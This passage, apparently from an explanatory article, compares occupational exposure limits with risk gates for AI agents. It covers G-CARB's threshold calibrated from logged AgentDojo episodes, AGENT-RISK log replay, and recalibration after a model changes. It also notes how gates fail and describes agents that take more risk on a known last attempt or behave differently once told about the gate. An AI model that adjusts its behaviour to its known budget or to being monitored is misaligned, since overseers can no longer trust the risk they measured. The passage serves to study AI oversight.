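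Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy. The proposal has no solution for agents that each stay within their own limit but end up collaborating by chance. It also depends on short runs being informative about long ones. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, models made more mistakes on the same early steps when the problem was longer, so evidence from runs of 10 actions may not apply even to the first 10 actions of a longer run.

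### A stopping threshold learned from logs

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) stops an agent when its next action looks too risky, whereas a cap on the number of actions stops careful and reckless agents at the same point. A simple program scores each proposed action from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the action doesn't go ahead, and a person or a sandbox takes over.

To choose the threshold, the researchers replay logged episodes (complete runs) that had no such gate. For each possible threshold, they find where the gate would have stopped each episode and check whether harm had already occurred. They then pick the most permissive threshold that satisfies

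(1 + number of episodes with harm before the stop) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of logged episodes and α is the tolerated risk. With 492 episodes and α = 5%, the gate may let through at most 23 harmful episodes. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next episode as if it were harmful.

The expected probability of recorded harm in a new episode is then at most α. The guarantee requires the episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that the new episode could just as well have been any of the logged ones. Steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, so the method does not require estimating a hazard rate at every step. But the guarantee holds on average over possible sets of logs, so a particular batch of episodes can exceed the limit. With n logged episodes, the smallest α the method can support is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would need at least 9,999 logged episodes.

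Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary tasks while some of the material it reads contains malicious instructions. They used 984 episodes from each of two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B, and randomly split the episodes into calibration and test halves 200 times. Average harm stayed within the limit at every setting they plotted.

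They also tested a gate calibrated on harm per step, which divides a harmful event by the number of actions the agent took:

| Model and limit | Harm per step | Episodes with harm | Episodes with harm, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

Harm per step was within the limit in all four cases, yet in three of them the per-step gate prevented no measurable harm. Dividing by the length of the run makes the harm look small, as it did with the idle steps earlier. If every run has 50 actions and 30% of runs contain one harmful action, only 0.6% of all actions are harmful. The comparison with G-CARB is imperfect because the per-step gate received only the proposed action, while G-CARB also received selected earlier steps.

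To meet the stricter limit of 5%, the gate interrupted about half of Qwen2.5's episodes, and the share of tasks completed without help fell from 44% to about 17%. It interrupted 99% of Qwen3's episodes. The method for selecting earlier steps, which follows data from one action to the next, did no better on AgentDojo than a random selection of the same size. Nobody has independently checked the program that recorded harm, and the guarantee covers only the harm that program records.

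### What agents lack and what they allow

Toxicologists can use old evidence because human bodies change slowly. *Dose-Response Relationship between Cumulative Occupational Lead Exposure and the Associated Health Damages* used 20 years of data from a Chinese smelter to estimate benchmark doses for airborne lead, and the lower bounds of those estimates were below the national limits. Those results should apply to someone who starts work at a smelter today. No agent has a 20-year record, and a developer may replace an agent's model within months.

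On the other hand, a developer can do experiments that no ethics committee would allow on workers. The developer can give an agent every permission in a sandbox and run it until it does harm, then repeat the task with fewer permissions. Because the test subject is the agent itself, the developer doesn't have to extrapolate as toxicologists do from rats to people, although the sandbox may still differ from real work.

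Developers can also replay logged runs to assess a change such as a stricter gate. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much this can establish. If the new gate would have acted exactly as the old one did, the logged result stands. If it would have stopped the agent, the log shows whether harm came first, provided it records when harm occurred. In the paper's tests, leaving out the timing raised the upper bound on harm by as much as 2.5 times.

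Zhao and colleagues tested two gates that refuse an action and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 episodes wasn't enough to decide whether either gate was acceptable, because a log can't show what an agent would do after a refusal that never happened. They then restored saved copies of the sandbox at the points where each gate would have refused, and let the agent continue. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. Hygienists can't use this method, because they can't return a worker to the moment before an exposure to try a different respirator.

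### A new model, or an agent that knows its budget

When a new model arrives, a developer might keep the old limit on the grounds that the models are similar. Hygienists have often done the same, and in 1968 about a quarter of the TLVs came from analogy with another substance. Paustenbach and colleagues warn that analogy can fail. The solvent in the first example, 1,1,1-trichloroethane, and its close relative 1,1,2-trichloroethane differ markedly in how strongly they affect the liver.

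The G-CARB results suggest that a limit set for one model may not hold even for the next model in the same family. At a 5% limit, the median threshold was 0.58 for Qwen2.5 and 0.25 for Qwen3. The procedure did not allow Qwen3 a threshold above 0.44 in any of the 200 splits. A developer who upgraded from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and kept the threshold at 0.58 would probably have exceeded the 5% limit, perhaps by a factor of almost two, since 0.58 was the median threshold for Qwen3 at a 10% limit.

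Changes outside the model can matter as much. In a constructed test with equal numbers of leaks and harmless runs, a calibrated gate stopped every leak. When Yu and colleagues kept the same threshold but hid both kinds of evidence the gate used to trace data, it stopped none. An update to the logging software could have a similar effect even if the agent itself didn't change.

The remedy is to recalibrate after each change, which takes several hundred episodes instead of several decades. According to Zhao and colleagues, old logs can supply the episodes in which the new model acts exactly as the old one did, and the rest need new runs, similar logged cases or a worst-case bound.

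An agent that knows its limit can change its behavior in response, a problem hygienists don't have because a worker's lungs can't react to an exposure limit. Suppose an agent has the rates used earlier, with e = 0.001 and h = 0.02, but takes more chances on an attempt it knows is its last, so that e rises to 0.01 there. With a budget of 11 attempts, the risk is 1.7% instead of 1%. Shortening the budget helps less than the formula implies, because the agent still has a last attempt. Even two attempts carry a risk of 1.08%, so the largest budget that meets the 1% limit falls from 11 attempts to one.

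No one knows how common such behaviour is. In Bouke's audit, 90 of the 102 evaluations didn't establish whether the agent knew its budget. Bouke notes that when an agent knows its budget, a risk measured at that budget is still valid for it, but can't be applied to another budget without a model of how the agent's behaviour changes. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that replay mispredicted live results when they told the agent about the gate. A developer should therefore test an agent with the budget it will have in use, and tell it as much about that budget as it will know then.
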